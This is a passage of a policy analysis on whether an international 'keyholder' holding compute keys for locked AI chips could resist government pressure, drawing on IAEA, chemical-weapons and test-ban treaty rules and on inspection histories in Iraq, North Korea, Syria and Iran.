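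The finding that formal rules hardly matter also looks less secure than the finding about practice. In his 2017 article, which used a slightly different index and 53 organizations, Lall found a correlation of 0.35 between independence on paper and in practice. He called it statistically insignificant, but by the usual test a correlation that large in a sample that size would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. In the book, leaving out the two funding measures changes the correlation from −0.05 to −0.19. This evidence is too weak to show that a treaty's protections for a keyholder are worthless.

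Lall finds more practical independence in institutions that work closely with many outside partners, such as charities and businesses, and in those whose work governments find hard to watch, such as field operations. Institutions that monitor whether states keep agreements tend to have less, although this link is not statistically significant once he controls for other factors.

A keyholder would fit this pattern badly. Governments would know within hours whether it had signed a licence, and its most obvious business partners would be the AI companies it was supposed to check. Its technical work might make it more independent, because Lall found in 2017 that organizations with more specialized work had more independence in practice. But the United States and China have plenty of AI experts, so the keyholder's staff would have less of an advantage over them than over most governments.

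### The selection problem

The sample does not include the IAEA or the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. This omission is part of a larger selection problem. States may delegate most where they care least, and if so, agencies with independent staff may do well because their work is less contentious.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Suppose that 40 of 54 bodies do low-stakes work and succeed 80% of the time, while 14 do high-stakes work and succeed 30% of the time. Independence makes no difference to either group. But states allow it in 30 of the low-stakes bodies and only 2 of the high-stakes ones. The success rates are then

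independent bodies: (30 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.3) / 32 = 77%

controlled bodies: (10 × 0.8 + 12 × 0.3) / 22 = 53%

Independence appears to add 24 percentage points even though it has no effect. Lall checks his results against many other factors, including the field an institution works in and how far one economy dominates its membership. None of these factors directly measures how much governments care about the institution's decisions.

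Lall's own cases suggest the worry is real. States gave wide formal freedom to the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), founded in 1945, and the World Food Programme (WFP), founded in 1962. According to Lall, they did so partly because they did not expect either agency to threaten important national interests. States would not make that assumption about an agency that could switch off frontier AI.

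The best reply also comes from comparing the same two agencies. They worked in the same field and started with similar formal freedom, for similar reasons, so the founders' low expectations cannot explain why they turned out so differently. At the FAO, food-exporting countries blocked a plan for a world food reserve, and committees of state delegates took over work that the rules gave to the director-general. The WFP's staff kept control of their plans and budget. Although the stakes had risen since the delegation, they pushed through projects in Cuba, Vietnam and other Soviet allies during the Cold War, despite informal opposition from the United States, the agency's largest donor.

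This reply shows that staff can sometimes resist a superpower, but food aid to Cuba only irritated Washington, whereas losing control of its largest AI clusters would be a matter of national security. Stone's work on the IMF is a closer guide because it compares borrowers that were important to the United States with borrowers that were not, all within one organization, so differences between agencies cannot explain the result. The same staff could apply the written rules to most countries and still make exceptions for those that mattered most to the United States.

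## What founding treaties promise about staff and boards

A treaty that created a keyholder would have to settle who gives the keyholder's staff orders, what protects them from arrest or lawsuits, and which votes could start or stop a signature. Existing treaties have such rules for inspectors and for a store of nuclear fuel. As written, these rules protect officials fairly well against a single government but poorly against a majority of governments.

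### Independent of governments, under the orders of a board

Under Article 100 of the *UN Charter*, signed in 1945, the Secretary-General and the staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states promise not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff according to General Assembly regulations and must put efficiency, competence and integrity ahead of geographical spread.

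Article VII of the IAEA Statute, which opened for signature in 1956, has almost the same ban on outside instructions. But it also requires recruiters to consider how much each member state contributes to the agency, which gives large contributors a claim on posts. And it puts the Director General "under the authority of and subject to the control of" the Board of Governors.

The ban covers only instructions from outside the agency, and the Board is part of the agency. If a similar keyholder had the same rule, a government that phoned its head to demand a signature would break the treaty, but the head would have to obey a board resolution demanding the same thing.

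Such a resolution might not need many votes. Two-thirds of the IAEA's 35 governors make a quorum, and most decisions take a majority of those present and voting. If only 24 governors attended, 13 could decide. The Board has traditionally worked by consensus, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*, but governments that badly wanted a wrongful release could abandon that habit without breaking any rule. A keyholder's treaty could forbid the board to give orders about individual requests, which the IAEA Statute does not do.

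The Statute also has no procedure for removing a Director General during the four-year term, so it is unclear whether "control" includes dismissal. It sets no limit on reappointment. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests allows its Director-General only two four-year terms, so someone in a second term would have no reason to please governments in the hope of a third.

### Can an official be neutral?

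The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev reportedly told the American journalist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. The Soviet Union was accusing Dag Hammarskjöld, then UN Secretary-General, of bias over the UN operation in the Congo, and wanted to replace him with a committee of three. Hammarskjöld answered Khrushchev in a lecture at Oxford in May 1961, *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact*. He conceded that officials have sympathies and ideals of their own, but thought they could keep these from influencing their official actions, as judges have to (Hammarskjöld, 1961).

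Hammarskjöld also thought the terms of employment mattered. An official on loan from a government for a year or two depends on that government for a future career. He accepted some such staff but warned of serious strain if they made up more than about a third of the secretariat. A keyholder could apply a stricter rule to the few officers who sign, and give them long appointments with no government job to return to.

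In 1952 and 1953, American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of Americans on the UN staff. According to Hammarskjöld, the UN's position was that dismissing people merely because a government suspected them would amount to taking instructions from that government, and Washington came to recognize this principle. But his predecessor, Trygve Lie, had dismissed American officials who refused to answer investigators' questions.

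A keyholder might face a problem that Hammarskjöld faced in the Congo. In July 1960 the Security Council authorized him to provide military assistance in consultation with the Congolese government. That government then split into rival groups, each with supporters abroad and each claiming to be the real government. The Council's members could not agree on what to do. Hammarskjöld argued that he still had to carry out the original decision, guided by the Charter, international law and consultations with member states.

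A national AI project's licence might be about to expire after a coup, with two groups claiming to be the government and the keyholder's board divided. Waiting for the board to agree would stop the chips, which might be what one group wants. On Hammarskjöld's view, the officer would still have a duty to decide and should expect the losing side to complain of bias. That is a reasonable account of the job, but Hammarskjöld was defending his own conduct, and the duty he describes is a heavy burden for one person.

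### What immunity would protect

Article 105 of the UN Charter gives UN officials the immunities they need to do their work independently. Hammarskjöld explained that the Charter's drafters foresaw clashes between officials and their own countries. The IAEA Statute grants similar immunities and leaves the details to separate agreements.

A 1946 convention on privileges and immunities sets out many of the details for the UN. UN premises are inviolable, so national authorities may not enter them without permission. Governments may not search or confiscate UN property, wherever it is. Officials are immune from legal proceedings over what they say, write or do in their official capacity.

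Suppose a keyholder had similar protections and kept its signing device, a sealed computer containing a share of a compute key, at its headquarters. The host country's police could not lawfully enter and take the device. If an officer refused a developer a licence, the developer could not sue the officer, and a prosecutor could not charge the officer over the refusal.

These protections restrain only governments that obey the law, and they do not stop hackers. The UN Secretary-General can waive an official's immunity, and should do so when the immunity would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN. If a keyholder had the same rule, an executive head who gave in to pressure could expose a signer who resisted it to prosecution. A host country could also cut the building's power or internet connection. If the chips needed licences that expire, a long enough outage would stop them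 without anyone touching the device.

The IAEA Statute covers seizure because the agency was expected to store nuclear material. Article IX makes the agency responsible for guarding its stocks against theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure". The agency must also spread them out, so that no country or region holds a large amount. The same precaution would suit compute keys. If a secretariat kept five key shares in five countries under a 3-of-5 rule, a host that seized one share would still need two more. It would make sense to avoid host countries that are also leading AI developers.

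### Finding a violation and acting on it

The IAEA Statute divides the job of dealing with a violation among several people and bodies:

1. Inspectors check nuclear material and records. They have a right of access at all times to the places, data and people they need, although the state may send its own officials along.
2. If they find non-compliance, they report it to the Director General.
3. The Director General must pass the report to the Board.
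4. The Board decides whether non-compliance has occurred, tells the state to correct it, and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials. The Security Council can impose sanctions, unless one of its permanent members vetoes them.

This division reduces some of the pressure on staff. But technical findings still influence the governors' decisions, so a government under suspicion has a reason to pressure the inspectors.

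For a keyholder, the main weakness is timing. The Statute sets no deadline for the Board's finding, and a "reasonable time" for correction could be months. A licence lasting only a few days could expire before the Board met.

### Two treaties with opposite defaults

Some inspection treaties set deadlines in hours, but they disagree about what should happen when the governing council is divided.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows any member to request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes this right as a key element of the convention's verification system. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* sets out the procedure:

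1. The accusing state sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time.
2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete, and staff begin preparing the inspection.
3. The council has 12 hours to stop it. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 out of 41, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused do not take part.
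4. If the council does not stop it, the inspectors go. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice of their arrival.

The nuclear test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, requires the council's approval first. Its procedure appears in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996):

1. The Director-General informs the accused state within six hours of receiving the request, and asks it for an explanation.
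2. The accused state has 72 hours to reply.
3. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request. At least 30 of its 51 members must vote yes, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. The accuser and the accused can speak but not vote.
4. If 30 members approve, the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. Otherwise preparations stop.

Once an inspection has begun, the inspectors send a progress report within 25 days and may continue unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. But they need a new majority in favour to drill for evidence.

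The starting default can decide whether an inspection happens. In a council of 51 where everyone votes, 39 members would have to object to stop an inspection under the chemical weapons rule, so 13 supporters would be enough for it to go ahead. The test-ban rule would require 30. An inspection with between 13 and 29 supporters would therefore happen only under the chemical weapons rule.

The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that the United States wanted test-ban inspections to proceed unless a majority of the council objected, because evidence might disappear during a debate. China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel were among the states that feared harassment or spying and wanted a large majority to approve each inspection. The chairman of the talks proposed requiring a simple majority in favour, or 26 votes. China said it could not sign on those terms,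 which threatened the whole treaty, and in August 1996 the United States accepted a threshold of 30. Governments would probably fight at least as hard over the voting rule for a body that could shut down their AI clusters.

Australia, building on a French idea, suggested that the default should depend on the evidence. An inspection based on data from the treaty's monitoring stations would go ahead unless two-thirds of the council objected, while one based only on a government's intelligence would need two-thirds to approve it. A keyholder could likewise give more weight to an objection based on a chip's records than to one based on a rival's secret information.

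### Why nobody has used the challenge inspection

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the Chemical Weapons Convention makes one very hard to block. After the United States and its allies bombed targets in Syria in April 2018, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that they should have requested an inspection instead.

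The convention's own rules may explain some of this reluctance. An accuser has to explain the basis for its suspicion, which could expose its intelligence sources. The accused may shield sensitive installations unrelated to the convention. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused looks innocent, and the council reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and can consider making it pay some of the costs. The accused can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. The convention encourages states to try private consultations first, which are much less risky.

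The same reluctance could affect compute keys if chips ran by default until someone complained. A government that suspected a secret project might stay silent to protect its spies. If licences expire, the developer has to ask the keyholder to renew them, so the system does not depend on someone making an accusation.

### The IAEA fuel bank

The closest parallel to a secretariat holding a compute key is the IAEA's fuel bank at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. It contains 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which IAEA figures suggest could power a large city for three years. The bank offers a last resort to countries that might otherwise build their own enrichment plants for fear of losing their foreign fuel supply. Such plants could also make material for bombs.

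Voluntary contributions of $150 million paid for the bank. The American investor Warren Buffett gave $50 million through the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, on condition that others contributed $100 million. Early IAEA figures include pledges of $50 million from the United States, €25 million from the European Union, $10 million from the United Arab Emirates and $5 million from Norway. Kuwait and Kazakhstan contributed later. If the United States paid its pledge in full, it and Buffett provided about two-thirds of the money. The Board approved the bank on 3 December 2010 with 28 votes in favour, none against and six abstentions, according to Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*. Pakistan was absent.

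A country that wants to buy the uranium must meet five IAEA criteria:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of fuel to a nuclear power plant.
- The country cannot get fuel from the market, another state or any other source.
- The latest IAEA safeguards report on the country found no diversion of declared nuclear material.
- The Board is not considering any safeguards issue involving the country.
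- The country has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that would cover the uranium.

The Director General decides whether the country meets these criteria and keeps the Board informed. The country must also sign a supply agreement and pay the full cost of restocking the bank.

This gives the Director General more power than the IAEA Statute's original plan for supplying nuclear material, under which the Board considers each project. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, regards the Director General as a neutral third party but acknowledges that countries the IAEA has criticized, such as Iran, might disagree. He argues that the Board offers some protection because a majority could reject a spurious accusation. But the fourth criterion excludes a country as soon as the Board is considering a safeguards issue, before it reaches any finding. A group of governments could therefore delay or block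 a sale by keeping the issue open, even though the Board no longer decides on each sale.

The IAEA also depends on other governments to deliver the uranium. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* explains that the agency owns and controls the bank, but Kazakhstan operates it under Kazakh safety and security law. The agency made a separate agreement with Russia to move uranium across Russian territory. The IAEA says the first delivery to the site took more than four weeks. Russia has its own fuel reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, where the IAEA's Director General decides on a sale but Russia has to release the uranium. A compute key would avoid these transport problems because a signature can be sent across a border in less than a second.

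No country is known to have bought uranium from the IAEA bank since its stock arrived in 2019. The bank may have discouraged suppliers from cutting anyone off, or the ordinary market may have met demand without it. Either way, no Director General has had to choose between a buyer that urgently needed fuel and a powerful government that wanted the sale stopped.

### One compute request under these rules

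Suppose a developer asks to train a model for three months on 50,000 locked chips. Of the 51 states on the keyholder's council, 20 support the request, six oppose it and 25 abstain. The council is also still considering a rival government's complaint that the developer's country broke the rules in the past.

| Rule borrowed from | How the keyholder decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | Staff report, then the council decides by a majority of those voting | Approved by 20 to 6, but with no deadline |
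| Chemical weapons inspections | Staff sign unless 39 council members object within 12 hours | Approved after 12 hours |
| Test-ban inspections | Staff sign only if 30 members approve within 96 hours | Refused |
| IAEA fuel bank | The executive head applies criteria set in advance | Refused until the council settles the complaint |

The test-ban and fuel-bank rules block the request, which is wrong if the developer is honest, and the other two allow it, which is wrong if the request hides a faction's plan to seize power. The votes are the same in both cases because they reflect what governments want, which may have little to do with how the chips will be used.

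If the keyholder applied the chemical weapons rule to orders to stop, any government could interrupt a rival's training run unless 39 members objected within 12 hours. Without a heavy penalty for abuse, the rule would encourage governments to obstruct their rivals.

Under the test-ban rule, the developer needs ten of the 25 abstaining states to change their position. A treaty can make their votes count, but we can't tell from it how they would vote under pressure from Washington or Beijing. The rule against outside instructions wouldn't help, because it protects only the staff. Council members represent their governments and are expected to take instructions from them.

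## IAEA inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Syria

The IAEA's work in Iraq, North Korea and Syria provides some evidence of whether inspectors will stand by an unwelcome finding, and whether anyone will act on it. Its inspectors missed a large weapons programme in Iraq before 1991. Later evidence has mostly supported the conclusions they have reached in these countries since then, including one that was unwelcome to the United States. They have had much less success in getting governments to act.

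### The programme that inspectors missed

For about a decade, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared nuclear sites. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the areas they checked took up little more than a quarter of it. Baute (2004), who ran the agency's Iraq office, explains in *Timeline IRAQ* that safeguards at that time covered only what a state had declared. Iraq did much of its secret work in undeclared buildings at the same centre. No government had to pressure the inspectors to keep this work hidden, because they had so little authority to look for it.

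That changed after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors access to any person, document or site. The first team noticed that a supposed transformer factory at Tarmiya had a suspiciously large electricity supply. Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large buried discs near Tuwaitha.

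A second team went looking for the discs, which were magnets for enriching uranium. Iraqi authorities kept the inspectors out of one military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors then arrived unannounced at another camp, where the equipment had turned up. While guards refused them entry, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by a back exit. Two colleagues chased it by car and found nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment. On 7 July 1991, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and declared nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported.

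The IAEA drew two main lessons, one technical and one legal. Inspectors began to wipe surfaces for dust, because laboratories can find uranium particles that a clean-up has missed. In 1997, the agency also adopted the Additional Protocol, a supplement to a state's safeguards agreement. States that accept it must tell the IAEA more about their nuclear activities and open more places to inspectors. But a state can decline, and this September the *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) was still urging Syria to bring a protocol into force.

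A keyholder that looked only at the workloads developers submitted would have the same blind spot. It could examine every request carefully and still miss a government training a forbidden model on unlocked chips in the next building.

### How American intelligence used UNSCOM

A separate UN commission, UNSCOM, dealt with Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM wanted to know how Iraq was hiding them, so at its request the United States installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the security services' coded radio messages. Arms Control Today, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that American officials gave UNSCOM's leaders the parts relevant to disarmament and withheld the rest. Press reports also said that the intercepts helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 air strikes.

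In March 1999, the *Post* alleged another operation, which CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* summarizes. American agents posing as UN inspectors had reportedly spied on Iraq's military for three years without UNSCOM's knowledge. The White House replied that all US actions were meant to support UNSCOM, but it would not discuss whether the commission had known. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* notes that UNSCOM's then-current and former heads denied knowing of any such operation.

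Accounts differ on how much control UNSCOM had lost. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said in an article archived by the Global Policy Forum that the UN ran the original eavesdropping until March 1998, when the United States took it over. The revelations about the eavesdropping can't explain why inspections stopped, since the inspectors left before the December bombing and the main stories appeared after it. But they gave Iraq a good argument against letting UNSCOM back in, and an article posted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1999) argues that they brought about its end. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, in 1999.

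The earlier arithmetic leaves out this kind of capture. UNSCOM's access was valuable in itself, so nobody needed to change its findings. A keyholder would receive confidential descriptions of the world's largest training runs, and a government could infiltrate it to steal those descriptions without asking for a wrongful release. Chinese and American developers would each have reason to suspect the other country's nationals on the staff.

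Refusing all help from intelligence agencies would not be a good solution either. Without the photographs of the discs, the IAEA might have taken much longer to uncover Iraq's enrichment programme.

### The Niger documents and the aluminium tubes

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, when the United States and Britain were arguing that Iraq was reviving its weapons programmes. As evidence of a nuclear weapons programme, they cited Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, supposedly for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and documents that appeared to show it buying uranium from Niger. In January 2003, the IAEA's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, asked the Security Council for a few more months of inspections, which he said could help avoid a war (UN News, 2003).

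He answered both claims on 7 March, in a statement that the agency published as *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. IAEA staff had compared the Niger documents with genuine letters from Niger's government and concluded, with outside experts, that the documents were not authentic. Some names and titles in them did not match the people who had held those offices, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed by Democracy Now!

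Iraq said the tubes were for copying an imported rocket. Inspectors examined designs, purchasing records and committee minutes, and found that Iraq had set the original specifications before 1987 by measuring a few of the imported rockets. They thought it highly unlikely that Iraq could have redesigned the tubes for centrifuges. After 218 inspections at 141 sites, ElBaradei reported "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

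His findings contradicted claims by the American president and secretary of state, as Warrick (2003) pointed out the next day in *Some Evidence on Iraq Called Fake*. Within two weeks, the inspectors had withdrawn and the invasion had begun. The IAEA's Board had no decision to make because the inspectors were working under a Security Council mandate.

Baute wrote in 2004 that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, had found nothing to contradict the IAEA's assessment. He was defending his own office, but the United States led the search and had strong reasons to look for a different result. Baute credits the agency's 137 member states, whose competing interests kept it independent of any one government's agenda. That may be part of the explanation, but ElBaradei also had a great deal of evidence and did not have to prove that no programme existed. He reported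 what his staff had found and asked for more time.

Baute also thinks the IAEA should have publicized its work better. By 2002, many officials who knew about its successes in the 1990s had moved to other jobs, and alarming claims on television drew more attention than dull technical reports. But the March findings were widely noticed and still didn't stop the war. The United States did not need the IAEA's permission, and it later opposed a third term for ElBaradei.

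### North Korea refuses a special inspection

North Korea resisted the IAEA's inspectors. *Time* magazine suggested that the agency was firm because it wanted to avoid another embarrassment like Iraq. Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves radioactive waste, so inspectors can check one against the other. In 1992, the IAEA found that the plutonium and waste did not match North Korea's declaration. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* explains that the mismatch pointed to undeclared plutonium.

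Two undeclared sites seemed likely to contain more of the waste. Safeguards agreements allow the IAEA to request a special inspection when its normal access is not enough, and the dispute then developed quickly:

- **9 February 1993:** The Director General, Hans Blix, requested access to the two sites. North Korea offered to keep talking but refused to let inspectors in.
- **25 February and 18 March:** The Board called on North Korea to cooperate. Between the two meetings, on 12 March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
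- **1 April:** The Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council.
- **8 April:** The Council encouraged the IAEA to keep consulting North Korea. It passed a resolution on 11 May but imposed no sanctions.
- **11 June:** North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

The Board backed its staff within two months, which is fairly fast for a committee of 35 governments, but its support did not improve the inspectors' access. In September, a North Korean minister told Blix not to "unilaterally insist" on inspection and called the nuclear issue political, according to a letter circulated by the United Nations. The sites were still closed in January 1994, according to a British minister's answer in Hansard (1994).

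The finding helped start a crisis that led to a 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea to freeze the North's nuclear programme. But the agreement came from bargaining between the two governments, and it lasted only until 2002. That December, North Korea expelled the inspectors. In a statement to the Board on 12 February 2003, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, ElBaradei said the country had been in "chronic non-compliance" since 1993. The Board again reported the non-compliance to the Council. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

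Those weapons show that the IAEA was right to be suspicious, but not how much plutonium North Korea was hiding in 1992. The inspectors never got the access they needed to find out.

### Syria and the bombed reactor

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. The United States did not brief the IAEA until April 2008, and by then Syria had cleared the site. Inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found uranium particles. Syria said that the building had been a missile facility and that the uranium came from Israel's bombs. It then refused to let inspectors return to the site or visit three others that might be connected to it.

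The inspectors had to work mostly from photographs, satellite images and the one set of samples. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) sets out how they tested Syria's story:

- The building's size and layout resembled those of a North Korean reactor at Yongbyon.
- Pumps brought enough river water to cool a reactor of that type, and a pipe carried water back to the river. A missile facility would not have needed them.
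- Syria said the pumps supplied a water treatment plant, but it connected them to the plant only after the bombing.
- The shape and distribution of the uranium particles made it unlikely that they came from the bombs.

On 24 May 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. It said it could not assess the other three sites.

The United States, which had supplied much of the intelligence, pressed the IAEA to find Syria non-compliant. Russia, China and several developing countries opposed such a finding, and some governments distrusted American intelligence after Iraq. *Problems Facing Syria's Referral to the UN Security Council* (Hibbs, 2011) says that the new Director General, Yukiya Amano, gave Syria about a year to explain itself because developing countries had nearly defeated him in his election. Amano used the time to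 find independent support for the American material, including French satellite radar images. If Hibbs is right, politics delayed the finding but did not change its conclusion.

Amano also never requested a special inspection. By 2011, the agency had carried out or requested only two, one in Romania at the government's invitation and one in North Korea, which refused. *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* reports that two former heads of IAEA safeguards said requesting one would have strengthened the case against Syria. Syria would probably have refused, but a refusal would have been clearer evidence of non-compliance than a disputed photograph.

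On 9 June 2011, the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and one member absent. Some abstainers objected that "very likely" was not certain, or that the bombing had already removed any threat. The resolution passed because abstentions did not count. If the Board had required a majority of all 35 members, a correct finding would have failed by one vote. The Security Council, where Russia and China have vetoes, then took no action.

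Confirmation took another 15 years. Bashar al-Assad's government allowed some sampling in 2024, shortly before rebels overthrew it. Arms Control Today (2025) reported that the new government promised full access in June 2025 and that the samples from one of the related sites contained processed uranium. In July 2026, Syria told the IAEA that it had discovered undeclared nuclear material, and the Director General visited the location a month later (Davenport, 2026, *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*).

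The IAEA's report of 1 September 2026 confirmed that the bombed building was a reactor under construction. Inspectors also accounted for about 73 tonnes of uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods, and established that Syria had made the fuel itself (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Eight days later, the Board agreed by consensus to end its 2011 finding. The reactor's purpose is still disputed. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, says its design suited producing material for nuclear weapons. Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, said that he saw no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea (Zappei, 2026, *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*).

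The 2011 assessment was therefore right about the reactor, but the inspectors had not found the fuel plant or the 73 tonnes of uranium. They found both when a new government wanted to cooperate. Neither the Board's vote nor the referral to the Council had secured that cooperation.

### If the inspectors could have blocked something

Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the IAEA cannot intervene against a state that breaks the rules. A keyholder's refusal would take effect without another vote, so one could object that the IAEA's record is little evidence about keyholders, and that its failures to change events in particular are irrelevant.

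The objection is partly right. Syria and North Korea gained by refusing to answer questions, because inspectors had to prove a violation. Expiring licences would shift that burden to the state, and a government that refused to explain a suspicious cluster would lose the use of it while the Security Council was still debating. This would work only on locked chips, because a state could run unlocked ones without anyone else's approval, as North Korea ran its reactor.

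The same default might have led to a wrongful refusal in Iraq in 2003. Iraq had no active nuclear weapons programme, but after three months of inspections ElBaradei still wanted more time. A cautious keyholder in his position might have withheld its signature throughout, and Iraq's critics could have defended that refusal by citing the country's long history of deception.

Staff with the power to block a government's actions would also face more pressure. The United States could tolerate ElBaradei contradicting it because its army could invade Iraq without his approval. If the invasion had required his signature, American officials would have had a much stronger reason to threaten, replace or deceive him. The IAEA's honest findings are good evidence that international staff can resist the pressure governments put on people they can ignore, but not that they could resist the greater pressure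 a keyholder would face.

As an invented example, suppose an inspectorate reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time and governments act on its conclusions 30% of the time. Its correct findings then decide the outcome in 27% of cases and its mistakes in 3%. In the other 70%, governments do what they would have done anyway. Suppose instead that a keyholder's decisions always take effect, but the extra pressure reduces its accuracy to 60%. Correct decisions then settle 60% of cases, more than twice as many as before, and wrong ones settle 40%, about 13 times as many. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the wrong decisions do. A single wrongful release of compute to a faction planning a coup could outweigh many correct decisions.

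## The IAEA and Iran from 2002 to December 2026

The IAEA has been investigating Iran's nuclear programme since 2002, and its staff have faced pressures there that they did not face in Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Iran has rejected inspectors by name and accused the Director General of helping its enemies. The United States and Israel have bombed sites that the agency was inspecting. By November 2026, the agency had been unable for a year and a half to account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched a little further.

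### Three and a half years to the first referral

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group announced that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA. Some of its information proved accurate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The main worry was centrifuges for enriching uranium. The IAEA investigated and reported that Iran had violated its safeguards agreement.

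The Board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005. Langenbach, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, notes that earlier resolutions had described breaches without using that term. A finding of non-compliance obliges the Board to report the case to the Security Council, but the Board took another four months to do so. North Korea's case had reached the Council less than two months after the agency asked for a special inspection.

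Diplomacy explains much of the delay. France, Germany and the United Kingdom had been talking to Iran since 2003, and Western governments wanted Russia and China on their side. Both abstained in September 2005, then voted for the referral on 4 February 2006 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*). The vote was 27 to 3, with Cuba, Syria and Venezuela against and five countries abstaining (UN News' *Annan hopes for talks on Iran’s nuclear ambitions*, 2006, also lists the abstainers). The Council then adopted six resolutions, some of which imposed sanctions, but Iran ignored most of their demands.

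### The cable about Yukiya Amano

In October 2009, a few weeks before Yukiya Amano became Director General, American diplomats in Vienna sent Washington a cable about their conversations with him. WikiLeaks obtained the cable, and the *Guardian* published it in 2010. According to the diplomats, Amano had reminded their ambassador several times that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and the handling of Iran. He had also said he would need to make concessions to developing countries, which wanted him to be independent.

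The cable is good evidence that American officials regarded Amano as an ally and that he was happy for them to think so, but much weaker evidence about what he did afterwards. The diplomats were summarizing his remarks and had some reason to report a success. Amano may only have been reassuring the governments that had supported him in his narrow election. The cable doesn't describe any finding that he changed or promised to change.

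Amano's later record is hard to interpret. In July 2015, Iran agreed with the P5 and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). A road map between Iran and the agency required Amano, as Director General, to write a "final assessment" of Iran's suspected past work on weapons. He delivered it on 2 December, and the Board closed the file on 15 December. Washington wanted the deal to go ahead, so the closure is consistent both with an honest assessment and with Amano doing Washington a favour.

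President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, but the agency kept reporting that Iran was complying. It reported breaches only from July 2019, when Iran began to exceed the limits. A Director General who did whatever Washington wanted would probably have found fault sooner. These years are a better test of the agency's independence than the earlier ones, but still a fairly weak test, because Trump could leave the deal without the agency's help.

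A similar leaked cable about a keyholder would do harm even if the keyholder had behaved perfectly, because any government the keyholder refused could quote it.

### How Iran reduced what inspectors could see

The arguments continued after the 2015 closure. From 2019, the agency pressed Iran to explain signs of undeclared nuclear material, including uranium particles at several undeclared sites. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board passed five resolutions telling Iran to cooperate. Russia and China opposed the first, partly because of doubts about the source of the evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Board Presses Iran*. Iran still treats the closure as final. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in his *Statement by H.E Reza Najafi before the Board of Governors* (2025) that Western governments were reopening issues the Board had resolved ten years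 earlier.

Iran could not stop the Board from voting, but it could reduce the agency's access or expand its own programme:

- **February 2021:** Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the JCPOA's extra monitoring. It first agreed to let the agency's cameras keep recording and to store the data, but later stopped the recording as well.
- **September 2023:** Iran withdrew its approval for several experienced inspectors. Rafael Grossi, who had succeeded Amano, said that it had removed about a third of the agency's core group of its most experienced inspectors for Iran. He called the move disproportionate and unprecedented.
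- **November 2024:** After another critical resolution, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60%, as the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* describes. Weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%.

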